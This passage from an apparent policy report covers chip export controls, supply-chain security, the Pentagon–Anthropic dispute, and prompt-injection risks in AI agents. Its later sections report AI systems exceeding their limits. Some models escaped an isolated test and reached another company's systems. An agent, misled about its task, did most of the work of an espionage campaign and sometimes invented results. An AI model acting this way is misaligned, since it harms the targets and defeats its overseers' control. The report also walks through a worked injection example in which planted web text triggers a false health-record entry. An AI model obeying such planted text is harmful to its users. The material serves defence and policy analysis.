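"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Based on the scores in the table, 758 H200s or 334 B200s would put a data centre over this threshold. The threshold is less than half the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small buyers, although that allowance limited a year's purchases, while the new threshold limits the capacity that serves the restricted companies. Data centres networked to work as a unit count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster between two buildings.

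The rule attaches to the chip rather than simply declaring that renting is an export, and whether a licence is needed depends on the service the chip provides. That need can arise after the sale, because export law treats a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer", even if nobody moves it. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips to serve local banks and a year later rents a large block of them to a Chinese laboratory, it then needs a licence, although only its customers have changed. The rule therefore amounts to a control on a service, and BIS has to follow data centres' contracts for years, where it once mainly had to track shipments.

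BIS reviews applications case by case. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. American-headquartered companies in those countries are exempt if exporters report the sales. The rule repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

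John Moolenaar welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which he chairs. He said that America's most advanced chips were not for sale to China. That is true of Blackwell chips under the January limits, but H200s can be sold there with a licence.

### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS's authority over rented chips still depends on an export, reexport or transfer abroad. A chip in a Virginia data centre has undergone none of these, so a Chinese customer who rents it over the internet appears to fall outside the November rule. Morrison Foerster also call some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", which leaves room for a legal challenge.

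The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, would deal with both problems by letting BIS regulate remote access directly. BIS would no longer need a shipment or a change of use to attach a condition to. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would cover foreign persons' use of the internet or cloud services to access items under US export control.

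The bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a 2024 version also passed the House but then stalled, and industry groups and foreign governments are wary of such broad power over an international service. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that two senators from each party sponsor the current Senate version. Supporters disagree about its wording, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that the bill would probably hinder adversaries but predicts that it would also limit American innovation.

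### Whether the controls work

Chinese companies found ways around the controls early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the speech-recognition company iFlytek used rented A100s, and reports accusations that SenseTime, known for facial recognition, bought restricted components through intermediaries. By August 2026, a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the review to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot that drew attention to the practice.

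The largest estimate of diversion comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that, according to the firm's data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each accelerator needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to a million accelerators. The $2.5 billion of servers in the March indictment would contain perhaps 60,000, assuming about $40,000 for each accelerator and its share of the server. Either the firm's estimate is much too high or prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade. The second seems more likely because smugglers hide their shipments, but one firm's own data isn't enough to confirm it.

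Sceptics can cite the March 2025 CSIS report, which found China's AI industry still competitive with America's despite the effort successive administrations had put into the controls. The policy has since become less consistent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, under conditions that are difficult to enforce.

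But the workarounds are also evidence that the controls limit access to chips. Companies don't pay smugglers or train models abroad if they can buy enough good chips at home. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies, which suggests that buying chips had become harder than renting them. The November rule restricts remote access but still allows small rentals and licensed ones.

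The rule's early effects are clearer for suppliers than for Chinese laboratories. AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The summary also relays reports that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks put related loans on hold. Some of the affected business presumably had nothing to do with China, and another government's denial policy has created a supply problem for the host countries.

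Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if the controls had never existed. Chinese laboratories' progress doesn't show that chips are unimportant, because the laboratories have also improved their methods and some may have gained from distillation. On this evidence, the controls raise costs and may cause delays, but there is much less reason to think they can keep a determined laboratory from building a strong model.

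### What the controls assume someone can see

A laboratory can check a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by testing a sample. Almost everything else in the rules depends on what others do with the chip later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that chip controls assume someone can verify who uses a chip after its sale and for what, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent power or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities, according to the paper. Chips that confirm their own location could help detect diversion, but they would not identify a remote customer.

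The November rule relies on data-centre operators to fill the gap. Their billing records show which chips each customer uses and for how long, but operators also have to identify the ultimate parent of, for example, a newly registered company in Singapore, even when that parent does not want to be identified.

A customer can also split its business across data centres. If a Chinese company rents 700 H200s from each of five unconnected sites, each site may remain below the threshold and its operator may notice nothing unusual. This would be awkward for training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites to do so might make them "linked" under the rule. Splitting is much less of a problem for running a finished model, because each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users.

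The exemption for recommender systems requires operators to know even more, since the same accelerators can switch between ranking videos and training a language model. Ansari cites software that distinguishes AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. However, researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Recommender systems are also AI, so an operator would need to know what a model is for to tell an exempt use from a restricted one, and confidential computing can hide that.

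## Supply-chain security

Export controls concern what leaves a country and who ends up using it, while supply-chain security mostly concerns what comes in. A hospital buying an AI server may want to know whether anyone altered it on the way, whether its maker could later be forced to act against the hospital, and whether spare parts will still be on sale in five years. People use "supply-chain security" for all three risks, though they vary independently. For example, a server that nobody altered can still come from a company that a hostile government controls, and an honest company may have its only factory in an earthquake zone.

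In 2026, the Pentagon used laws against sabotage to exclude an American AI company after a dispute over contract terms. Judges have disagreed about whether those laws allow this.

### Has anyone tampered with the component?

A buyer can check a component against a record of where it came from. For software, the record is usually a digital signature. The publisher signs a file with a secret key, the buyer's machine checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the file since.

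A software bill of materials lists the packages in a program and their versions, and a hardware bill of materials does the same for chips and boards. These inventories do not detect tampering, but they save time once it is discovered. After the malicious PyTorch component was discovered, an organisation with a current inventory could search the inventory for it, while one without had to examine its machines.

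Firmware needs a check that runs each time the machine starts. In "measured boot", each piece of code calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of the next piece before running it. A security chip then combines that fingerprint with the value it already holds:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next piece)

Each value depends on every earlier one, so changing any piece of the firmware changes the final value. The chip signs that final value, and the owner compares it with the one genuine firmware produces. This would catch many altered servers, as long as the attacker can't change the first code that runs. It wouldn't catch flaws in genuine firmware, such as the vulnerabilities NVIDIA's researchers found in server controllers.

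All these checks also depend on the supplier's own records and keys. In an attack discovered in 2020, Russian intelligence officers got into the system that SolarWinds, an American software company, used to build its updates, and added malicious code. SolarWinds then signed the updates and distributed them to roughly 18,000 customers. The signatures were valid because the code was added before the company signed the updates.

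### Can the buyer trust the supplier?

A supplier that is honest today can also become dangerous later. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and American officials often cite it as a reason to distrust Chinese suppliers even when there is no evidence against a particular company. Inspection can't detect an order that a government hasn't yet given, so governments usually exclude suppliers they distrust. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act, for example, bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and from contracting with companies that rely on it.

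Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019, extends exclusion to private purchases. It lets the Commerce Department block transactions in information and communications technology, which it defines as hardware, software or services mainly meant to process, store or communicate data electronically. A transaction must pass two tests before the department can block it:

- The technology comes from someone whom a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or can direct, or who is subject to its jurisdiction. The department's list of adversaries includes China and Russia.
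- The transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or an otherwise unacceptable risk to national security.

The Commerce Department can act against one company or write a rule for a whole class of products. In June 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. New sales had to stop in July, but existing customers could receive updates until late September, since antivirus software soon becomes a security risk without them.

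### The connected-vehicle rule

The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on connected vehicles is the closest American precedent for covering hardware and software together. A modern car has cellular, Wi-Fi and satellite links, and someone who controls them might collect data on the driver or interfere with the car. The rule covers these connectivity systems and the software that lets a car drive itself. It applies to suppliers with sufficient ties to China or Russia, including an American carmaker's subsidiary if it is incorporated in China.

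| What the rule restricts | When the restriction begins |
|---|---|
| Connectivity and automated-driving **software** from covered suppliers | Model year 2027 |
| Connectivity **hardware** from covered suppliers | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |
| Sales by **carmakers** linked to China or Russia of connected cars that contain the covered technology, even if they build the cars in America | Model year 2027 |

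Carmakers get about three more years to replace hardware because they have to find a new supplier, redesign the part and test it in the vehicle. Software can be replaced faster, and it was also more urgent because its supplier can often alter it remotely after the sale. The rule exempts older software if the covered supplier does not maintain or change it after 17 March 2026.

Even in this rule, Commerce had to define the boundary between hardware and software. The definition of covered software excludes most open-source software. It also excludes firmware, which the rule restricts mainly through the hardware that contains it. Commerce had proposed that companies submit inventories of their hardware and software, but after industry objected, it settled for annual declarations of conformity, with evidence kept on file.

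The rule shows that one policy can cover hardware and software when the reason for concern is the same. The concern that Beijing could direct a supplier applies equally to the supplier's modem and its code. Hardware and software can share a legal authority, an ownership test and an enforcement office, and still have different deadlines. But the rule doesn't require replacements to be secure. A carmaker could comply by replacing a well-made Chinese communications unit with an American one full of vulnerabilities. The rule therefore offers little guidance on problems such as prompt injection, where a trusted supplier's product follows instructions in text written by an outsider.

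Imports are also easier to control than exports. The carmakers and importers that must comply do business in the United States, where officials can demand their records and fine them. Carmakers also share the government's interest in keeping American cars working safely, even if they dislike the cost. To control an exported accelerator, the government has to find out who uses it abroad, often against that user's wishes. A restricted buyer may also find another source abroad, whereas a country can close its own market without its allies' cooperation. This advantage is smaller for software, because a foreign supplier can keep sending updates to a car years after it crosses the border.

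### Will supply continue?

A government can temporarily protect against supply disruptions by stockpiling. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a reserve of critical minerals with about $12 billion in funding. Minerals store well, but accelerators are less suited to stockpiling because they lose much of their value when the next generation appears.

Domestic production is a longer-lasting solution, but it takes years to build. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, some of it for Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company's factories in Arizona. A country that fabricates chips at home can still be exposed to disruptions at other steps in the supply chain. The Arizona factories depend on foreign equipment, and the first Nvidia Blackwell wafers made there, in 2025, had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

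Agreements among allies are based on the assumption that no country will make everything. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, when the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed a declaration on securing supply chains for AI. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. Taiwan took part in the first meeting but didn't sign at the launch. The declaration covers minerals, energy, chips, networks and AI models, so it is at least as broad as NSPM-11's technology stack. It commits members to cooperate on investment and on protecting sensitive technology, but it doesn't bind them to supply one another in a crisis.

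Membership doesn't exempt a country from American suspicion either. Singapore was a founding signatory, and less than a year later the November 2026 chip rule listed it as a likely route for diversion. Each decision is defensible, but a Singaporean data centre has to plan its purchases around both.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began as a negotiation after the Pentagon had already vetted the company as a supplier. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million.

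That autumn the Pentagon asked for a clause making Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

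Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that it had no statutory basis for that order. The formal designations, dated 3 March, rested on two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

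| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | A 2010 measure for defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Who poses the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
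| **Court** | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| **Ruling** | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that its terms amounted to an "operational veto". He also cited Anthropic's increasingly hostile statements to the press and an occasion when its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. In court, the government stopped relying on the idea that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and argued instead that the company might deliver a poisoned update.

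Anthropic replied that it can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each replacement first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and had offered to help the military move to another supplier.

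### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also found that the company didn't fit the definition in § 3252, which she read as aimed at "covert acts or hacks" and not at open positions on contract terms. Many software vendors could hide something in an update. She wrote that Anthropic differed from them because it asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

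The procedure behind the designation was also weak. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon could still use lawful means to stop buying Claude.

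The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more AI regulation.

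Much of the decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority took the word to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive. The test was therefore "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as a response to deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to different threats. The majority has a fair textual point, since the 2018 law doesn't require an adversary. But "manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, and it would be odd for the last item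 to include an ordinary licence condition.

The courts also seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can control Claude, partly because they were describing different things. A model trained to refuse some requests will refuse them wherever it runs, without any signal from its developer, so Claude can decline a task even if Anthropic has no remote access to it. The California record includes one such problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That opacity is a good reason to test any model before relying on it, but a weaker reason to exclude Claude, because the government conceded in California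 that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes. Anthropic has won against one designation, but the other remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor.

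### Does the tool fit a dispute over terms?

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that when a commander's system stops working, the motive makes no difference to the commander. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the designation, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of mission-critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. NSPM-11's clause on commercial entities reflects the same concern.

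That worry is reasonable, but it is mainly about whether supply will continue on acceptable terms. No one showed that Anthropic had tampered with Claude, and the evidence that it might do so was thin. A buyer who fears a supplier's conditions can negotiate different ones, keep a second supplier ready, or buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. He also threatened, as an alternative, to use the Defense Production Act, which is a tool for securing supply. That would have treated Anthropic as essential within days of his calling it a risk.

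Exclusion under § 3252 also skips the usual procedures for barring a contractor. Lin thought this made sense for foreign spies and terrorists, who generally lack due process rights or would be unlikely to use them. Anthropic was an American company arguing openly by email, and it had no plot that advance notice could have exposed.

The government's better argument is that even if the Pentagon declines to buy Claude, a subcontractor might build it into a product that the Pentagon does buy. Lin answered that Michael never raised this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules appear to offer ways to deal with it. The Pentagon could also add a requirement about AI models to its contracts, and it would apply to every vendor with similar restrictions.

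The D.C. Circuit's reading has drawbacks beyond this case. Henderson pointed out that any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable would now count as a risk. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about airing disputes. This is a poor incentive for security, because the military has time to plan around limits that a supplier states during negotiations, but may discover them during an operation if the supplier keeps quiet to protect its contract.

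## Vulnerabilities in AI agents and their protocols

An AI agent can act on instructions in the web pages, emails and files it reads, even when strangers wrote them. This is called prompt injection. Vetting suppliers doesn't prevent it, because a buyer can only vet the suppliers it knows about.

### Why an agent follows what it reads

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text, which includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of any web page it reads. It generates its output from the whole sequence. Developers label the parts and train the model to give the user's instructions priority over those in a web page. This training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a web page, but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

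Databases once had a similar flaw. If a website pasted a visitor's text straight into a database command, the visitor could type a command and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by fixing the command's structure before adding the visitor's text, so that the database could no longer mistake the text for a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this solution doesn't carry over to prompt injection because ordinary language lacks the formal grammar that separates instructions from data in database commands. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has concluded that prompt injection may be impossible to eliminate completely for this reason, according to *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government by the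 Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

A harmless example shows the steps. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, test agents on scenarios such as a tutoring booking that ends in an unrelated entry in a health tracker. A version that starts from a web page would go like this:

1. A user asks an agent to read a tutoring company's page and book a chemistry lesson. The program running the agent sends the model this request and a list of tools, which includes one for booking lessons and one for recording blood pressure.
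2. The model asks to open the page. The program fetches it and adds its text to the model's input.
3. Among the prices and times, the page has a sentence asking for a blood pressure reading of 118 over 76 in the user's health record.
4. The model calls the health tool with those numbers, and the program carries out the call.
5. The model books the lesson and tells the user that it has done so.

The user now has a false health record, although nobody broke into anything. The same steps could move money if they used a payment tool instead of the health tool.

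Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals because a model that would otherwise follow a planted instruction may refuse to delete someone's files when it recognises the harm. A pointless request tests whether the model keeps to the user's task. The researchers add that an attacker could combine innocent-looking steps into a harmful action.

### What MCP does and where trust enters

Without a common format, connecting ten agents to fifty tools could take 500 connectors, one for each pair. A common format cuts that to 60, one for each agent and each tool. The best-known such format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 and its main competitors adopted the following year.

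A company that wants agents to use its calendar runs an MCP server, a program that offers the calendar's functions as tools. The agent's software connects to the server and requests a list of the tools. The server returns each tool's name, accepted inputs and plain-language description, and the software passes these to the model. When the model requests a tool, the software sends the call to the server and gives the model the result.

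MCP standardises the format of a tool's description but can't guarantee its accuracy. The model reads the description, so a malicious server can use it to give the model instructions before anyone uses the tool. The server can also show a harmless description when the user approves the connection and change it later.

Somebody else therefore has to vouch for the tool, and marketplaces don't always do this well. FDD cites an analysis by the security firm Koi, which found that 824 of about 10,700 add-on "skills" for agents on the marketplace ClawHub, or nearly 8 percent, were malicious. These skills are not MCP servers, but anyone installing either has to decide whether to trust a stranger's code. A digital signature wouldn't show that the publisher was honest, and even an honest publisher's email tool will still deliver malicious emails.

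An agent's permissions determine how much damage a bad decision can do. An agent that only needs to find a free hour should be able to read the user's calendar, but not delete appointments or open mail. In practice, granting broad access once is easier than working out what each task needs, and anyone who misleads the agent can use the extra permissions.

Identity is harder, because a request passes from a user to an agent to a tool. Suppose an employee asks a company agent for a salary report. If the agent signs in with its own powerful account, the payroll system may release figures that the employee isn't allowed to see. If the agent hands over the employee's access token, a digital pass that lets its holder act for that person, a malicious tool might use it elsewhere. The usual remedy is a short-lived token that works for only one service and grants limited powers. MCP's 2025 rules forbid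 servers from forwarding the tokens they receive to other services, but developers can choose whether to use MCP's authorisation system at all.

Even a perfect identity system wouldn't have stopped the false blood pressure reading, because the call came from the user's own agent with the user's valid permission. Identity checks can establish whose authority an agent is using, but not whether that person wanted the action.

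### Limiting what a misled agent can do

If developers can't guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions, they can limit what happens when it follows them. They can have an ordinary program check each tool call against fixed rules, which planted instructions can't change, before carrying it out. For the tutoring task, a rule that allowed only the tutoring tools would have blocked the health entry. Such a rule applies least privilege, the old security principle of giving each user or program only the access it needs.

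Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested a system of this kind called Progent. It cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8 percent to 4.2 percent, and an attack tailored to Progent did no better, at 2.6 percent. They used a small, weak model and only one template for the tailored attack, and they present the result as a single data point. The result is still encouraging because tailored attacks had earlier defeated twelve defences, most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Those defences mostly worked by training the model or filtering its text.

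Least privilege works less well when an attack uses a permission that the task requires. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An email assistant may well need permission to mark messages as read, so restricting its tools wouldn't help.

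Separating untrusted data from the agent's planning offers stronger protection. In a system called CaMeL, the model plans its actions from the user's request, and a separate program tracks the source of each piece of information. Text from an email can supply a date or an address, but it can't add a step to the plan. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of a set of tasks under attack, with no successful injections of the kind it was built to stop, while an undefended system completed 84 percent. The drop in completed tasks is modest, but adopting CaMeL means rewriting the agent, and some useful tasks, such as following a repair manual, require the agent to take directions from what it reads.

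Confirmation steps require a person to approve an irreversible action, such as a payment, before the agent takes it. They work best when they are rare, since people who see fifty requests a day stop reading them. The request should also show the actual tool call, not just the model's summary, because a misled model may describe the action misleadingly. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues studied usually counted as successful only if they stayed hidden from the user.

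Logs help investigators trace an attack, though they don't prevent one. For each tool call, a useful log records the user, the agent, the tool, the permission and the text that preceded the call. Few people will read such logs as they accumulate, so an organisation needs software to look for unusual actions and someone with the authority to cut off the agent's access.

### How often attacks succeed

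Two public contests provide the largest samples. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which nearly 2,000 people competed in spring 2025 to make agents break their rules. Some chatted with the agent, and others planted text for it to read. Dziemian and colleagues ran a later contest that used only planted text.

Developers also run automated attacks on their own models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of the model as a coding agent. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 16 cooperating AI agents to search for text that would cause an unwanted tool call.

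| Test | Agents and scenarios | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contest, 2025** | 22 models, 44 scenarios | About 1.8 million | More than 62,000 (3.4%) |
| **Contest, reported March 2026** | 13 models, 41 scenarios | 271,588 | 8,648 (3.2%) |
| **Anthropic, September 2026**, without injection filters | Fable 5.1, 40 scenarios | 8,000 | About 740 (9.26%), in 31 scenarios |
| **Anthropic, September 2026**, with injection filters | Fable 5.1, 40 scenarios | 8,000 | About 160 (2.05%), in 18 scenarios |
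| **Google DeepMind, November 2026**, without product-level defences | 7 models, 100 scenarios each | Up to 320 per scenario | In 34 scenarios for the best model and 99 for the worst four |

The second contest used newer models and different rules, so the contests' similar overall rates don't show that agents failed to improve. In 2025, planted text was much more effective than direct conversation, with a success rate of 27.1 percent compared with 5.7 percent. (These rates are per user session, so they are higher than the per-attempt rate in the table.) OpenAI found the same pattern in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and 3.77 percent of indirect ones.

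Models also differ widely. In the later contest, attackers succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low rate per attempt gives less protection than it seems to, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If attempts were independent, a 0.5 percent success rate per attempt would give attackers a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since some scenarios are much harder than others. In a separate coding test of Opus 4.5, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt and 63 percent with a hundred. If those attempts had been independent, the rate with a hundred would have been 99 percent.

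A model's resistance to known attacks is also a poor guide to its resistance to new ones. Fable 5.1 failed 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt against a library of 1,804 attacks from earlier contests. It failed more than 9 percent of the time without filters against an attacker trained on the test scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But attackers succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in 27 of 40 coding scenarios without filters, and in 11 with them, according to Anthropic's September system card.

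All these tests favour the attacker. Contestants in the later contest could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they needed, information outsiders rarely have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit on how easily a single planted text can mislead an agent. But a real attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and needs to mislead only a few of the agents that read it.

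Some defences have improved. Anthropic reports that attacks on browser agents had a success rate of 8.0 percent against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6 percent with the company's older safeguards and 1.4 percent with newer ones. Its products now scan tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and some have a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls, where an attacker has to get past both. In the coding tests, turning on the scans reduced successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but attackers still got through at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios.

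### Attacks carried out with agents

In prompt injection, an outsider misleads someone else's agent, but attackers can also use their own agents as tools. Anthropic disclosed a prominent case in November 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The operators told the model it was doing defensive security testing. It then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data.

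Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The operators used mostly ordinary open-source tools, and the model sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work. The novelty was how much work a few operators could delegate to the model.

The attackers who deceived the model were its users. Least privilege and confirmation steps would have done little to stop them, because they chose the agent's permissions and could approve its actions themselves. Anthropic and the targets were best placed to stop them. Anthropic could watch for suspicious accounts and train its models to refuse, and the targets could fix the unpatched systems and default passwords that such campaigns exploit. The bypassed safeguards at issue in the June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models also concern what users can get a model to do.

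The same model can have weak safeguards against misuse and little resistance to injection attacks. When the British and American AI institutes tested Kimi K3, an openly released Chinese model, in July 2026, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten tries, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. It was also one of four models that resisted only one of Google DeepMind's 100 injection scenarios. The first result matters to anyone a Kimi user might attack, and the second to Kimi's own users.

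An agent can also cause harm without a hostile outsider or a malicious user. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company thought was an isolated test, had got out and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment and reject the popular claim that the models went rogue. This would be a safety failure under the test of intent used by Lin and colleagues, but the security measures that limit a hijacked agent would also have helped.

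### What governments offer

Governments mostly respond to these problems with tests, standards and advice. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute helped design or judge the public contests, and both received the full data from the later contest. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents, with responses due by 9 March.

FDD replied that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which someone let the agent do something it should never have been able to do. It recommends starting from the outcomes an agency can't accept and designing the system so they can't happen. This approach is well suited to defending against prompt injection because it doesn't depend on predicting the attacker's wording.

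FDD's other proposals are more specific:

- NIST, which includes CAISI, should revise its guidance on secure engineering and software development to cover agents, and federal buyers should require compliance.
- CAISI should set up a national testing service, perhaps with the Energy Department's laboratories. Agencies should test agents before approving them and again after significant changes.
- NIST should speed up its security controls for single agents and groups of agents, and publish interim advice for agencies that already use them.
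- The government should set up a centre for sharing reports of AI incidents, and support research on how attackers use agents.
- Agencies should require a bill of materials showing the origins of a model's data and components.
- The White House should run a task force across agencies, which should hire more experts and pay outside researchers to find flaws.

FDD presents the threat mainly as one from Russia, China and Iran, but most of its proposals would work equally well against an amateur in the United States. The main exception is the bill of materials, which FDD wants partly to reveal Chinese influence on training data. That could help a buyer judge a supplier, but the buyer would learn little about whether the finished agent follows planted instructions.

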